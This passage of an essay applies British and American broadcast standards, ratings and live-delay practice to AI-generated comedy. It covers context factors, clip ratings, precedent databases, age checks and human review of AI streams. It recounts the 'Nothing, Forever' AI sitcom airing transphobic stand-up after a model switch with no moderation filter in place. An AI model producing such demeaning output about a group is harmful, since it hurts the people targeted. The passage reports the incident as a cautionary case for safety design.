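In the research announced in Ofcom's *Context and intent shape audience views on offensive language* (2026), people also asked who was saying something and why. Ofcom's eight factors don't explicitly include the speaker or the speaker's intention. A British broadcaster can consider both under editorial content or audience expectations, so the omission rarely matters. It matters more for a generator, which could do reasonably well on the eight factors but badly on speaker and intention.

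The BBC requires producers who want to use strong language to consider who says it, to whom and in what tone, and how the other person reacts. For racist and discriminatory language, they also consider whether the speaker's identity makes a difference and whether the speaker is describing their own experience.

A generator has no experience of its own to describe. The joke about the restaurant's accessible entrance would still work, because it is funny whoever tells it, but other jokes depend on the teller. When a blind comedian describes walking into a lamp post, the audience laughs along with someone who has lived through the embarrassment. If a company gives the same line to an animated character with a white stick, the blindness is only part of the character's design. A blind writer who used a generator could restore some of the justification for the joke, but only if the audience knew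 the writer was blind.

A known persona is easier to create. An AI performer that tells dark jokes every night for two years teaches its regular viewers what to expect, as the *Top Gear* presenters did. Even Frankie Boyle's reputation wasn't enough to excuse his jokes. A company can't create the same expectations on the first night by telling a model to talk like him, because the audience has no history with that performer.

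Reactions to a joke are less useful as evidence when a machine produces them. If a comedian insults a guest and the guest roars with laughter, viewers can see that the guest doesn't mind. In a fake interview, the same system may write both the insult and the laugh, so the laugh shows only that someone wanted the guest to seem amused. A reviewing model should ignore the laugh, at least when the joke is about a real person.

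A company can have the system record the target and point of each joke before writing it, then have a reviewer check whether both are visible in the result. This gives the company most of what it needs without settling the debatable question of whether a generator intends anything. A note made in advance is better evidence than an explanation produced after somebody objects, but it proves very little by itself. Channel 4 had a respectable purpose for Boyle's jokes, but Ofcom judged them by what viewers had heard.

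### When a clip leaves its setting

People share the funniest or most shocking few seconds of a programme, which are often the seconds that most need context. A clip of Archie Bunker that ends before his son-in-law replies shows his bigotry unchallenged. A clip of Brand's joke that ended just before she called it a fantasy would omit one of the reasons Ofcom cleared it.

The BBC requires a separate justification whenever producers reuse racist or discriminatory language in another setting, including a shortened version for social media. It also asks them whether the shortened version has enough context. The BBC can do this for clips it makes, but it can't control what viewers record on their phones.

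An AI company has the same problem and a partial remedy. It could have the reviewing model judge each joke twice, once with the whole scene and once with only the ten seconds around it. If the joke passes only with the whole scene, the company knows that it will come across badly in a short clip. The company could have the generator put the reply or the disclaimer in the same sentence as the offensive line, where it is harder to cut. If that would ruin the timing, the company has to decide whether the joke is worth the risk.

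### Are context rules too vague?

Under a test like Rule 2.3, a broadcaster can consider every listed factor carefully and still be surprised by the verdict, because Ofcom doesn't say how much each one counts and reserves the right to consider others. This seems unfair to the broadcaster, and it may also be bad for comedy, since people who can't tell where the limit is tend to stay well short of it.

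The American record is good evidence for the objection. When the singer Bono swore once during the 2003 Golden Globe awards, the FCC's staff decided that the broadcast wasn't indecent. The commissioners overruled them the next year and then applied the stricter approach to programmes that had aired before the change. In 2010 a federal appeals court struck down the policy as unconstitutionally vague. The judges noted that the FCC had found "bullshit" but not "dickhead" patently offensive in a police drama. The FCC had also allowed the swearing in the war film *Saving Private Ryan* but not in a documentary about blues musicians. Dozens of ABC stations had refused to show *Saving Private Ryan* in 2004 because they couldn't predict how the FCC would rule.

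In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the penalties because the broadcasters had not had fair notice. It did not decide whether the FCC's test was too vague. The FCC only had to judge sex and excretion. Ofcom applies a looser test to a much wider range of material, so it might be expected to do worse.

The usual reply is that decisions make the rule clearer over time. Ofcom admits in its guidance that its rules cannot anticipate every situation, and it refers broadcasters to the bulletins in which it publishes its rulings. A producer can learn from the *Tramadol Nights* decision, but not from the list of eight factors, that a late slot, a warning and a famous performer will not justify a joke about a real child's disability. English judges have developed much of the law on negligence in the same way, starting from little more than the idea of reasonable care.

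Ofcom's decisions are a weaker guide than a court's, however. It judges each case on its own facts and expects public standards to change, so an old ruling may no longer apply, as the repeat of the 2008 sketch showed. Ofcom explains its decision when it investigates a programme, but its bulletins list most of the complaints it drops with little more than the programme's title and the number of complaints. Producers therefore learn more about what went wrong in the bad cases than about what was acceptable in the rest.

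Precedent seems to work well for jokes that resemble a decided case and badly for new ones. I doubt more bulletins would have settled the argument about Brand, since the BBC and Ofcom knew the earlier decisions better than anyone and still disagreed. Such disagreement is a real drawback of judging by context. The Green Book's fixed bans avoided it but had other drawbacks.

An AI company could accumulate precedents much faster than a regulator. Its human reviewers could write two or three sentences on each difficult joke, giving the verdict and the deciding factor. They should do this for jokes they approve as well as those they stop, to avoid the gap in Ofcom's bulletins. At 20 decisions a day, they would have more than 5,000 within a year, and the reviewing model could look up the most similar ones before judging a new joke.

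The system would have to look for cases with similar circumstances as well as similar subjects. A search for jokes about disability would match Boyle's routine with a blind comedian's story about a lamp post, although the speaker, target and likely hurt are all different. The company could test for this by changing one fact at a time in a decided case. Moving Boyle's jokes from 10pm to 11pm should not change the reviewing model's answer, but replacing the boy with his mother, an adult who had sought publicity for years, probably should. If the answer is the same every time, it depends on the subject and not the context.

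People should keep writing the decisions, even though a model could do it more cheaply. If the reviewing model added its own verdicts to the collection, it would later rely on them as precedent, and one early mistake about a racial slur could lead to many more.

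## Matching material to its audience

A broadcaster can change the context of a joke without changing its words, either by moving the programme to an hour when fewer children are watching or by warning viewers what is coming. Both methods have kept on the air a good deal of material that a standards office would otherwise have cut.

### Using the clock

NBC tried the first method in the 1950s with a British police series, *Fabian of Scotland Yard*. According to Radio Age, the network pulled five of the films from early evening because it thought their mixture of violence and sexy negligees unfit for children. Once the series had a later slot, Stockton Helffrich's office released four of them for adults but withheld the fifth, which explained a supposedly perfect crime too well. Moving the film to a later hour would have kept most children from seeing it, but an adult could still have copied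 the crime.

Britain's watershed is the same idea applied to every channel. Under the BBC's guidelines, the protected hours run from 5.30am to 9pm, and the change at 9pm should be gradual. A programme at 5pm should be safe for a child watching alone, while one at 8.30pm may not be, and the strongest material should normally not air until well into the evening. A show that starts before 9pm and ends after it normally has to meet the pre-watershed standard throughout. Radio has no watershed, so producers think about when children are likely to be listening, such as during the school run.

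American stations may broadcast indecent material from 10pm to 6am, a period lawyers call the safe harbor. In 1992 Congress tried to start it at midnight for most stations, but at 10pm for public stations that went off the air by midnight. A federal appeals court ruled in 1995 that Congress had not justified treating the two groups differently, so the start was set at 10pm for all stations.

Scheduling by time of day is a crude way to match material to its audience. A teenager who stays up late can watch adult comedy, while a night-shift nurse who would like some at lunchtime can't. Scheduling also works only if viewers share a time zone. The BBC doesn't normally apply a watershed to its news channel abroad, because viewers in different time zones see it live. A continuous AI sitcom on the internet has the same difficulty, since 9pm in London is 4pm in New York.

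### Labels and locks

In 1996 Congress required new American television sets to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their rating. The industry introduced the ratings the following year, and the networks rate their own programmes. The ratings run from TV-Y, for all children, to TV-MA, for adults, with extra letters for content such as coarse language and violence.

Rating a comedy consistently takes practice. In TV Technology's *The Importance of Being Decent* (about 2005), NBC's head of standards, Alan Wurtzel, described how staff reviewed old shows and tried to agree on how to label them. He admitted that the analysis was "open to interpretation".

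The same article describes another way to suit different audiences. PBS, the American public television network, sometimes sent its stations two versions of a programme. For the drama *Dirty War*, the producers shot alternative takes without the strongest swearing, and many stations chose not to show the version that kept it. Shooting a scene twice costs money, so broadcasters could do this only occasionally. A generator could write a mild and a strong version of every joke at almost no cost, although the mild one might not be funny.

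The BBC labels its stronger on-demand programmes with a "G for Guidance" icon and a short description of their content. Parents can put those programmes behind a PIN. The BBC asks for labels that are "clear and factual, but not inappropriately explicit". This is sensible, because a warning that repeated an offensive joke would upset the people it was meant to protect.

Ofcom's *Audience protection measures in practice* (2025) reviewed ratings, warnings and PINs on streaming services and found them broadly adequate. Viewers liked PINs, but the controls didn't always work consistently across devices. This matters because a parent who has locked the television may reasonably assume that the tablet is locked too, and stop checking what the child watches on it. Viewers also wanted more specific warnings, without too many extra steps before watching. The UK government has decided not to make uniform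 ratings, PINs and warnings compulsory for on-demand services, and has left Ofcom to keep assessing what each service does.

### What replaced the watershed online

The BBC accepts in its guidelines that the watershed has no direct equivalent online. If someone hasn't signed in, the BBC bases its recommendations on what audiences expect from the service and whether it is likely to appeal to many children. Signed-in users aged 16 or over can get personal recommendations, but these must still fit what audiences expect of the service. The BBC may therefore recommend different programmes to someone who likes filthy stand-up, but it still applies the same standard.

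In the July 2026 draft of its code for BBC online material, Ofcom replaced the scheduling rules with a duty to take "all reasonable steps" to protect people under 18 from unsuitable material. These can include age ratings, warnings, parental controls and age assurance (any method of checking or estimating someone's age). The draft also counts restrictions on children's access as part of the context, so a PIN can help to justify a joke online, as a late slot does on television.

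Ofcom proposed dropping the broadcasting definition of a child as someone under 15, a definition it linked to families watching together at home. Online measures can treat a 9-year-old and a 16-year-old differently, whereas a programme at 8pm reaches both.

Ofcom also consulted in May 2026 on a code for the most-watched streaming services. In its response, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that services should not have to keep re-auditing large catalogues as social norms change. It wanted Ofcom to judge a programme mainly by the standards at the time it was added. Cost is a fair objection if someone has to watch everything again. But old comedy keeps finding new viewers, who will judge it by current standards. How much work a re-audit takes depends largely on how the service recorded its original decision.

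### Rating a whole catalogue

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rates films for UK cinemas, and its staff watch each one. It classified 1,315 cinema features in 2025, the most in its history. Streaming services have far more to rate, so since 2019 Netflix has produced BBFC ratings for its own catalogue.

Netflix staff watch a programme and tag violence, sex scenes and swearing, according to a news report on Nordot. An algorithm then turns the tags into an age rating. Wiggin's *British Board of Film Certification and Netflix announce new age ratings partnership* explains that the BBFC acts as auditor and works with Netflix to keep the ratings consistent with BBFC guidelines. BBFC's *Netflix first UK streaming service to achieve 100% coverage* reported that every film and series on the UK service had a rating, and that parents could use the ratings to filter a child's profile.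 The arrangement will last until at least late 2028. Amazon's Prime Video moved to a similar one in July 2025.

This design is useful because people record what happens in a programme and a separate set of rules determines what age it suits. If the BBFC became stricter about a word, Netflix could in principle change the rule and recalculate the ratings without watching anything again. That would meet much of the CCIA's objection, at least for words and nudity. It wouldn't help with a sketch whose meaning had changed, unless somebody had tagged who it was making fun of.

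The BBFC's pilot system, CLEARD, uses the same separation to generate ratings for several countries from one expert viewing. For HBO Max's UK launch in March 2026, the BBFC also used an AI tool to find violence, nudity and strong language. Staff checked what the tool found and decided every rating, completing the entire catalogue in six months. The BBFC estimates that without the tool, the job would have taken one person about 1,570 working days, or roughly seven years.

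None of this shows how often the ratings are right. The BBFC's publicity relies more on parents' opinions of the ratings. In a 2025 survey, 96% of parents who remembered seeing the symbols on Netflix found them helpful, but a parent who hasn't yet seen the film can easily find a wrong rating helpful.

Australia has tested Netflix's ratings more directly. The Department of Communications and the Arts' *Report on pilot of Netflix Classification Tool* (2019) describes a trial that began with a diagnostic phase in December 2016 and ended with an evaluation phase in May 2018. The trial tested whether the tool's decisions were "broadly consistent" with those of the Classification Board, the country's official ratings body. The department's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019) then combined random and targeted checks.

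In a later submission to the Australian government, Netflix reported that the Board's latest half-yearly review had found only one title that failed the test. Netflix had rated that title too strictly, and the Board lowered the rating by one step. The failure rate depends on how many titles the Board checked: one failure in 20 would be 5%, and one in 200 would be 0.5%. Netflix also reported that fewer than 1% of the tool's decisions drew complaints, but this is weaker evidence because most people who disagree with a rating probably don't complain.

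### Questionnaires and trained coders

Far more games and apps are released than films. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a group of national and regional ratings bodies, rates them through a questionnaire. Developers answer questions about content such as violence, sex, language and gambling, and software applies each member's rules to the answers, so nobody at a ratings body has to play a game before it is rated. The same game can receive different ratings in Germany and Brazil.

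The Classification Board's annual report for 2024–25 gives an idea of the scale:

| Who made the decision | Decisions in Australia, 2024–25 |
|---|---|
| IARC questionnaire (online and mobile games) | 394,619 |
| Amazon's tool | 3,907 |
| Accredited classifiers | 2,958 |
| Netflix's tool | 2,237 |
| Spherex, a tool used by several distributors | 1,110 |
| The Board itself | 821 |

The Board made about 0.2% of the decisions. It can revoke a tool's rating and substitute its own, and it has delegated this power over IARC ratings to trained government staff. A rating is more likely to be checked if somebody complains, the content worries the community or the media take an interest. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes that matter to many people, but an obscure game could keep a wrong rating indefinitely. The developer who answers the questions may also want a low age rating, because it means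 more customers.

The Netherlands relies more on training. Its ratings body, NICAM, runs Kijkwijzer, a system in which broadcasters and distributors have their own staff trained as coders. A coder watches the programme and answers a questionnaire that covers violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drugs and coarse language. Software turns the answers into an age rating and a set of symbols. Dutch channels have to hold programmes rated 16 until 10pm. The public can complain about a rating, and NICAM can fine a company that gets one wrong.

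Australia's accredited classifiers do similar work. They complete government training and pass an exam, and the Board can overrule them. The number of decisions they made rose from 162 to 2,958 in a year, largely because Warner Bros. Discovery used them to rate 1,603 titles for the launch of HBO Max. Training is worth the expense when the questions need judgement, because two people will agree on whether a character swears but may disagree on whether a scene is frightening or a joke is cruel.

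### Labelling a joke when it is made

An AI comedy company could label every joke before releasing it. Australian Classification's *Classification tool ratings* already defines a classification tool as something that "a person or artificial intelligence" can use. A reviewing model could answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether the joke contains strong language, refers to sex, mentions a real person or makes fun of a disability. Fixed rules would then turn the answers into an age rating and a short warning. If the company kept the answers, it could recalculate the ratings whenever the rules changed.

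The generator shouldn't fill in the questionnaire by itself, much as a games developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own game. The reviewing model will make mistakes too, so people would need to check some of the labels. If they checked 300 jokes at random and found no wrong ratings, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were wrong. On 100,000 jokes a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 bad labels. Checking more of the jokes labelled as suitable for children would make sense, because mistakes there do the most damage. The company should report those checks separately, because only the random ones give a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

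Labels easily go missing when people share clips, so the BBC builds the information into the content itself. A company could store a video's label in the file's data, but the label disappears if someone records the screen. A caption in the picture survives a recording, but anyone can crop it out. An invisible watermark could carry a reference number, but this only helps if the platform looks it up. A company could cheaply use all three, and the label would then often survive the loss of one.

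A clip also needs a rating of its own, since ten seconds of an adult sitcom may be perfectly suitable for children.

### Checking who is watching

A rating protects children only if the service can tell which users are children. Britain now has a lot of experience with age checks, mostly from pornography and social media. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. According to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026), among children whom a service asked to verify their age, the share who faced what Ofcom calls a highly effective check rose from 25% to 43% between July 2025 and January 2026. That is fast progress, but more than half still faced only a weaker check.

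Ofcom doesn't accept a user's own statement of their age as a highly effective age check. It also has "serious doubts" about some systems that infer age from a person's behaviour on a platform, which may have failed to recognise large numbers of children. A chatbot company that infers age from conversations may make similar mistakes, because a primary school teacher who asks for ten jokes about fractions may look like a ten-year-old, and a clever twelve-year-old may write like an adult.

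Age checks can also send people elsewhere. Many pornography sites that introduced them lost a lot of visitors, while some sites without them became more popular. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age checks. Most comedy is much milder than pornography, so asking for a passport before a joke with one swear word would be excessive, and most people would leave. A company could offer general-audience material to anyone and require a proper age check only for the strongest material.

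### Letting adults choose

Once a service has confirmed that a user is an adult, it could let them decide how much offence they will accept. Separate settings for swearing, sex, cruelty and dark subjects would work better than one scale from mild to outrageous, since many people enjoy swearing but hate jokes about illness. Users should also choose the settings themselves. If the service inferred them from behaviour, someone who watched a nasty clip twice out of disbelief might be shown more like it.

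The case for personal settings is that a single public standard fits many people badly. Broadcasters had to use one because everybody received the same programme, so viewers with unusual tastes lost jokes that would have offended only other people. A generator can write for each person, and an adult who has asked for brutal jokes about hangovers needs little protection from them.

One drawback is that the public would have less to argue about. People could argue over *Little Britain* because they were all discussing the same sketch. If everyone's comedy is different, the people most likely to object to a joke may never see it, and the people who do see it have asked for it. A company could mistake the lack of complaints for proof that its jokes were widely acceptable. To avoid this, it could publish samples from each setting and survey people who hadn't chosen that setting.

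Personal settings wouldn't remove the need for a common standard. Many users will never open the menu, so the company's default will be the standard for most of its audience. A company operating in Britain could at least base that default on Ofcom's research and explain any departure from it.

A viewer's settings also can't give permission on behalf of the people in a joke. A cruel joke about a real child, like the fifth *Fabian* film, has a problem that a different audience won't solve. The BBC's rule for signed-in users suggests a workable compromise, in which people choose freely within a limit that applies to everyone. The limit would cover serious harm to real people and the worst abuse of whole groups, while users would mostly decide for themselves about swearing and sex.

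Reclaimed slurs are the hardest material to match to an audience. Black or gay audiences may want comedy that uses them, and a single limit for everyone would rule it out. But if a setting allowed those words, people who wanted them for abuse could use it too. The company could permit them only in particular shows with a human writer from the group concerned, which would serve some of that audience but wouldn't help someone asking a chatbot for a joke.

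## Supervising live and continuous output

Ratings and warnings only work if somebody knows in advance what a programme contains. In a live show, nobody can be certain what a performer will say until they say it, and a continuous AI stream has the same problem at all hours. Broadcasters have mainly relied on a cut-off switch and a short delay, both of which depend on someone being ready to use them.

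### From the organist to the dump button

Neatorama's *Curses! The Birth of the Bleep* (2013) dates the first case of broadcast censorship to 1921, when Olga Petrova, an outspoken vaudeville performer and friend of the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger, went on the radio station WJZ. Radio engineers got their emergency switch the same year. Using the switch left silence, so the networks later kept an organist ready in a standby studio. The Museum of Broadcast Communications repeats a story from 1932 about a government spokesman who supposedly said "damn" while describing progress against the Depression. In the story, a signal light alerted the organist, whose arpeggios replaced the spokesman on the air nationwide.

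If the story is true, the nation also heard "damn", because an engineer can't cut a word before hearing it. A short broadcast delay solved this problem. In 1952 the station WKAP in Allentown, Pennsylvania, started recording its phone-in show and playing the tape back six seconds later, using a second playback head further along the machine. Part of the reason was legal, since the FCC let stations broadcast recorded telephone calls but not live ones.

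Digital delay equipment arrived in 1977, with a "dump" button. When someone presses it, the machine deletes the few seconds of stored audio and jumps to the live sound, often without listeners noticing. But the station then has no delay left, so a caller who immediately swears again will be heard on air. The machine rebuilds the delay by slightly lengthening the pauses in people's speech, which takes about a minute.

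From 2000 to 2002 the British station Talksport ran a phone-in, *The Human Zoo*, that put callers on air without screening them and relied on a delay and a dump button. It is a fairly close precedent for an AI stream, though an AI stream, unlike a phone call, can continue indefinitely.

### Live comedy at NBC

NBC has broadcast *Saturday Night Live* since 1975. The show now airs live across the mainland United States, but until 2017 the West Coast saw it on tape a few hours later. According to EBSCO's *Saturday Night Live and Censorship*, the network's standards office has kept an editor in the control room. It has also made many decisions before the broadcast, by watching rehearsals and asking for sketches to be rewritten or dropped.

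Rehearsals don't bind the performers, though. Dan Aykroyd once played a refrigerator repairman whose trousers slid down whenever he bent over. The censor saw this in rehearsal and ordered him to cover up, but Aykroyd ignored the order during the live broadcast. The censor knew what was coming but could have stopped it only by cutting away from the sketch.

NBC could edit the show's tape before it aired on the West Coast. After the comedian Martin Lawrence improvised a crude opening monologue about women in 1994, the network censored it for western viewers and bleeped him in several sketches. Lorne Michaels, the executive producer, banned him from the show. When Jenny Slate accidentally swore in her first episode in 2009, western viewers heard "freakin'". When NBC later repeated the episode in which the singer Sinead O'Connor tore up a picture of the Pope, it replaced that performance with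 the one from her dress rehearsal. Rehearsal footage makes a good replacement because it fits the gap and the standards office has already seen it.

Some jokes passed every stage and still drew complaints. In June 1993 NBC deleted a joke about President Clinton's daughter from a repeat because many viewers had protested when it first aired six months earlier.

A company can't rehearse an improvising generator in quite this way, since it will produce different material in the live show. Running a new show in private for a week would still be worthwhile, because it would show the company what sort of bad jokes to expect, even if it didn't reveal every one.

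### A written procedure

Channel 4's *Producers Handbook* contains a detailed procedure for live programmes on the British channel. The commissioning editor, the channel's executive in charge of the show, does much of the work:

1. Before the show, the editor takes legal advice, has the production team briefed and refers difficult guests or items to a more senior manager. The production company tells guests, including bands, what language to avoid.
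2. The legal department decides whether a lawyer should attend, stay on a telephone line or simply be on call.
3. The editor or a deputy attends the broadcast and makes sure that the producer, the lawyer and the studio floor can reach each other. Live sport and phone-in quizzes are exempt.
4. If somebody says something offensive, the presenter distances the channel from it and tries to apologise immediately, unless this is likely to provoke a difficult guest into something worse. For strong language before the watershed, an apology is compulsory, and an announcer gives it after the programme if the presenter hasn't.
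5. Afterwards, staff edit the remark out of any repeat or mark the recording so that nobody repeats it uncut. They also urgently contact the people responsible for catch-up viewing and for the "+1" channel, which shows the same programme an hour later.

Channel 4 also warns editors that a delay may affect the defence to libel for live programmes, presumably because a broadcaster with time to remove a remark can't easily argue that it had no control over what was said.

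### Two failures at the BBC

The BBC had done much of this preparation before the Glastonbury music festival in June 2025. Its staff had judged one act, Kneecap, too risky to show live and had rated seven others high risk. One of the seven, the punk duo Bob Vylan, led the crowd in chanting "death, death to the IDF" (the Israeli military) while the BBC streamed the performance with no delay.

Tim Davie, then the BBC's Director-General, told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the team handling Bob Vylan's set had planned to deal with any trouble by putting warnings on the screen or cutting the stream (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He said the team, whose members had years of experience with live events, put up the warnings but left the stream running. IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, adds that the team then concentrated on keeping the set from appearing separately on iPlayer, the BBC's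 streaming service. Meanwhile, for more than four hours, viewers could rewind the live feed and watch the set. The BBC's complaints unit later found a breach of the rules on harm and offence (BBC News, *BBC partly upholds complaints over Bob Vylan set*).

A delay would have given the team time to stop the first chant, but only if they had decided to stop it. They could have cut the rest of the set at any moment and chose not to. The BBC has since changed its procedure for live music in three ways:

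- It will not broadcast or stream any performance live if it rates the act as high risk. Davie told the committee that such acts would go out on a delay.
- Someone from Editorial Policy will be on site at major festivals.
- Staff will get more detailed guidance on when to withdraw a live stream.

The guidance may be the most useful of the three, because someone who has to decide during a performance what is bad enough to stop it will be tempted to let it run a little longer.

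In February 2026 the BBC had a delay of about two hours and still broadcast a racial slur. John Davidson, a campaigner with Tourette syndrome, involuntarily shouted the word twice within ten minutes at the Bafta film awards. The BBC had expected something like this and had planned to bleep or edit out the strongest language. According to the BBC's account in Screen Daily (2026), editors working in a truck at the venue heard and removed the slur shouted while the actress Wunmi Mosaku was on stage, but missed the one shouted while Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were presenting an award. When people reported that someone had shouted a slur, the editors assumed they meant the one already removed.

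The programme stayed on iPlayer until 11.47 the next morning. The complaints unit decided that this had "aggravated the offence", according to TheWrap's *BAFTAs N-Word Incident Deemed a ‘Clear Breach’ of BBC Editorial Standards* (2026). In April the BBC promised better real-time monitoring of broadcasts and clearer instructions on removing programmes from iPlayer, Screen Daily reported.

Two hours was plenty of time to remove one word, but the editors needed to know which moment the reports were about. An AI company should be able to find that moment more easily, because its system can keep a timed script of everything the characters say. Anyone who receives a report can search the script for every use of the word, including the ones nobody noticed.

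### "Nothing, Forever"

The AI sitcom "Nothing, Forever" had thousands of viewers when it went wrong in February 2023, a long time ago for this technology. Skyler Hartle and Brian Habersberger of Mismatch Media streamed it on Twitch around the clock as a parody of *Seinfeld*. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the dialogue for four friends in a New York apartment, and the main character, Larry Feinberg, regularly performed stand-up.

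The show ran on a version of GPT-3 called Davinci. One Sunday the model began to fail, and viewers saw a series of empty rooms. To avoid downtime, the makers switched to a less capable model called Curie. Larry then appeared at a club where nobody was laughing and said he was thinking of doing a bit about how being transgender is a mental illness. He also suggested that all liberals are secretly gay and that transgender people are ruining society. Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days.

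Hartle told Kotaku that he was "super embarrassed" and didn't defend the routine as a joke about a terrible comedian. A human writer might have, since Larry remarks that no one is laughing.

The makers gave two explanations of why no filter had stopped Larry. Kotaku quotes them as saying that they had been using OpenAI's moderation tools all along, and that the tools had worked with Davinci but not with Curie. Gizmodo's *Twitch Kicks AI-Generated Seinfeld Show Off Air After Not-Jerry Makes Transphobic Remark* reports an update on the show's Discord server, in which they said they had "mistakenly" thought they were using the moderation system, when they had never put it in place. The second explanation is probably the better one, because it is less flattering to the makers and they gave it after looking into the problem.

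Under the first explanation, the makers tested a filter with one model and wrongly assumed it would work with another. Under the second, the show never had a filter, and its jokes had been acceptable only because Davinci happened to write acceptable ones. The makers could easily have missed this, because a missing filter looks the same as a filter with nothing to block. A company can tell the difference by sending the filter a line it should block, perhaps once an hour, and sounding an alarm if the line passes.

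Before the show returned, the makers promised to install OpenAI's moderation system, to look for a second one as a backup and never to fall back on Curie again. 404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’* reports that the show came back in March with a new cast, led by Leo Borges, who opened each episode by writing his blog instead of doing stand-up. Habersberger said he couldn't explain why the characters had changed. Many fans hated the new version, and months later only 30 to 70 people were watching at any time. Hartle admitted that there was no way to keep up with the show except "consuming it when you can and letting it wash over you", so the makers might have been asleep if Leo had said something as bad as Larry did.

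Current models write far better comedy than GPT-3 and are much less likely to produce Larry's routine unprompted. But the filter would still have been missing with a better model, and viewers can now supply some of the prompts. In September 2026, N3on was worried enough about this to ask viewers of his supposed AI double to behave. Such a request is unlikely to protect a real AI stream, because the viewers most likely to ignore it would enjoy the result.

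### A minute in hand

A six-second delay gives reviewers time to catch a swear word, but not to decide whether a joke about a politician's illness is fair. A much longer delay would make it difficult for a human performer to talk with callers or guests. A company can allow more time for review if it uses a generator that writes and animates scenes faster than they play, because it can always have some finished scenes waiting.

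Suppose each 30-second scene is ready 60 seconds before it is due to air, and the reviewing model flags a joke in one of them. The times below are invented.

| Step | Seconds taken | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewing model checks the script, picture and sound | 5 | 55 |
| The person on duty notices the alert and opens it | 10 | 45 |
| The person watches the joke and the lines before it | 20 | 25 |
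| The person decides | 15 | 10 |

That leaves ten seconds to swap in another scene. The audience notices nothing, because earlier scenes are still playing.

Two alerts close together are more of a problem, because each one occupies the person for 45 seconds. A channel with a joke every 15 seconds has 240 an hour, and a reviewing model that flags just under 6% of them, as in the earlier worked example, would raise about 14 alerts. Those take only 11 minutes in total to handle, but two or three are likely to arrive while the person is busy with another, and most of these will run out of time.

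The system should therefore drop a flagged scene by default if nobody has time to check it. Replacing three scenes an hour would take 90 seconds of filler, which few viewers would mind. Broadcasting by default would air unchecked jokes that the reviewing model had already flagged as suspicious.

Having scenes ready two minutes ahead would solve most of this, since a second alert could wait its turn and still be dealt with in 95 seconds. The delay would matter very little for a sitcom. But an AI character that chats with its viewers, as Neuro-sama does, can't take two minutes to answer a question. The reviewing model has perhaps a second, and the person on duty, like the engineer in 1921, can only cut the output after everyone has heard it. The company should keep a character like that away from the riskiest subjects altogether.

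Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five employees, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall ill. A show with 50 viewers can't pay for that. It could generate new material for a few hours a day while one of its makers watches, and play episodes they have already checked the rest of the time.

### Before leaving a stream running

A company can check most of the following in an afternoon:

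1. **The backup passes the same tests as the main system.** Someone should switch to the backup model on purpose, in private, and read what it writes for this particular show.
2. **A failed filter stops the stream.** If the filter crashes or takes too long to answer, the system should treat that as a refusal. Someone should unplug the filter to make sure.
3. **Safe filler is ready.** The company needs a few hours of approved scenes, stored where an outage at the model's supplier can't affect them. The early BBC used a film of a potter's wheel. "Nothing, Forever" could have stayed with its empty rooms, which for a sitcom about nothing were almost in character.
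4. **One named person can cut the feed.** That person needs written examples of what to cut and must not have to ask anyone first. The same button should stop viewers from rewinding.
5. **The generator can't return to the subject.** Channel 4 forbids presenters to mention a libellous remark again. A generator bases new scenes on earlier ones, so staff have to delete the remark from its script history, or the other characters may start discussing it. A person should also write the apology in advance, because a generator asked to apologise for a joke may well repeat it.

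## Handling complaints

Some unacceptable jokes will get past any system of review, and the audience is usually the first to notice. The BBC and Ofcom have formal complaints procedures. These depend on an investigator being able to hear the same joke the complainant heard, which is easy with a radio programme but often impossible with a chatbot.

### From the listener to Ofcom

On 16 October 2025 Radio 4 broadcast an episode of *Call Jonathan Pie*, a comedy about an angry phone-in host. The BBC's complaints report for 6–19 October 2025 lists 103 complaints about it, mainly that the strong language was gratuitous. A listener who wanted to pursue such a complaint would have gone through the stages in the BBC's *Complaints Framework and Procedures* (2020):

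| Stage | Who replies | Time allowed to complain | BBC's target for replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Audience Services | 30 working days after the broadcast | 10 working days |
| 1b | A BBC manager or a member of the editorial team | 20 working days after the first reply | 20 working days |
| 2 | The Executive Complaints Unit (ECU) | 20 working days after the second reply | 20 working days, or 35 for a complex case |

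The listener had until 27 November to complain. The complaint should give the programme's title, date, time and channel, and if possible identify the part that caused offence, in no more than 1,000 words. The BBC can refuse to investigate a complaint it considers trivial, misconceived, hypothetical, repetitious or otherwise vexatious, but it must explain why, and the listener can ask the ECU to review the refusal. It may also ask people to reword a complaint that contains gratuitously offensive language, which could include quotations of the swearing they object to.

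When many people complain about the same thing, the BBC may summarise their points and send everyone the same reply. This is reasonable for a hundred complaints about the same swear words, but the reply may not mention a listener's unusual objection, because the BBC can leave out points it considers minor.

The people who reply at stage 1b may know why a word was in the script, but they also have a reason to defend it. The ECU, which ruled on Jo Brand's battery acid joke and Bob Vylan's set at Glastonbury, is supposed to be independent of the programme-makers' interests. The programme-makers can usually see the complaint and respond to it. The ECU can uphold a complaint in full or in part, reject it, or call it resolved if the BBC had already done enough to put things right. But it is still part of the BBC, and the Director-General can overrule it. The BBC publishes the ECU's reasons when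 it upholds or resolves a complaint, and occasionally when it rejects one.

If the listener answered every letter the same day and the BBC met its usual targets, the process would take 50 working days, or ten weeks. If both sides used all the time allowed, the final decision would come 27 weeks after the broadcast. Some decisions do take that long. The BBC's report for 20 April–3 May 2026 includes a complaint about offensive language in a news bulletin broadcast more than six months earlier, on 9 October 2025. The ECU did not uphold the complaint.

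Probably fewer than 1 in 100 complaints about BBC programmes reaches the ECU. The BBC reported receiving 2,850 such complaints between 4 and 17 May 2026, and the ECU made 19 findings in the same fortnight. Those findings mostly concern older programmes, so the ratio is only rough. Some of the people whose complaints went no further were presumably satisfied, and others must have given up.

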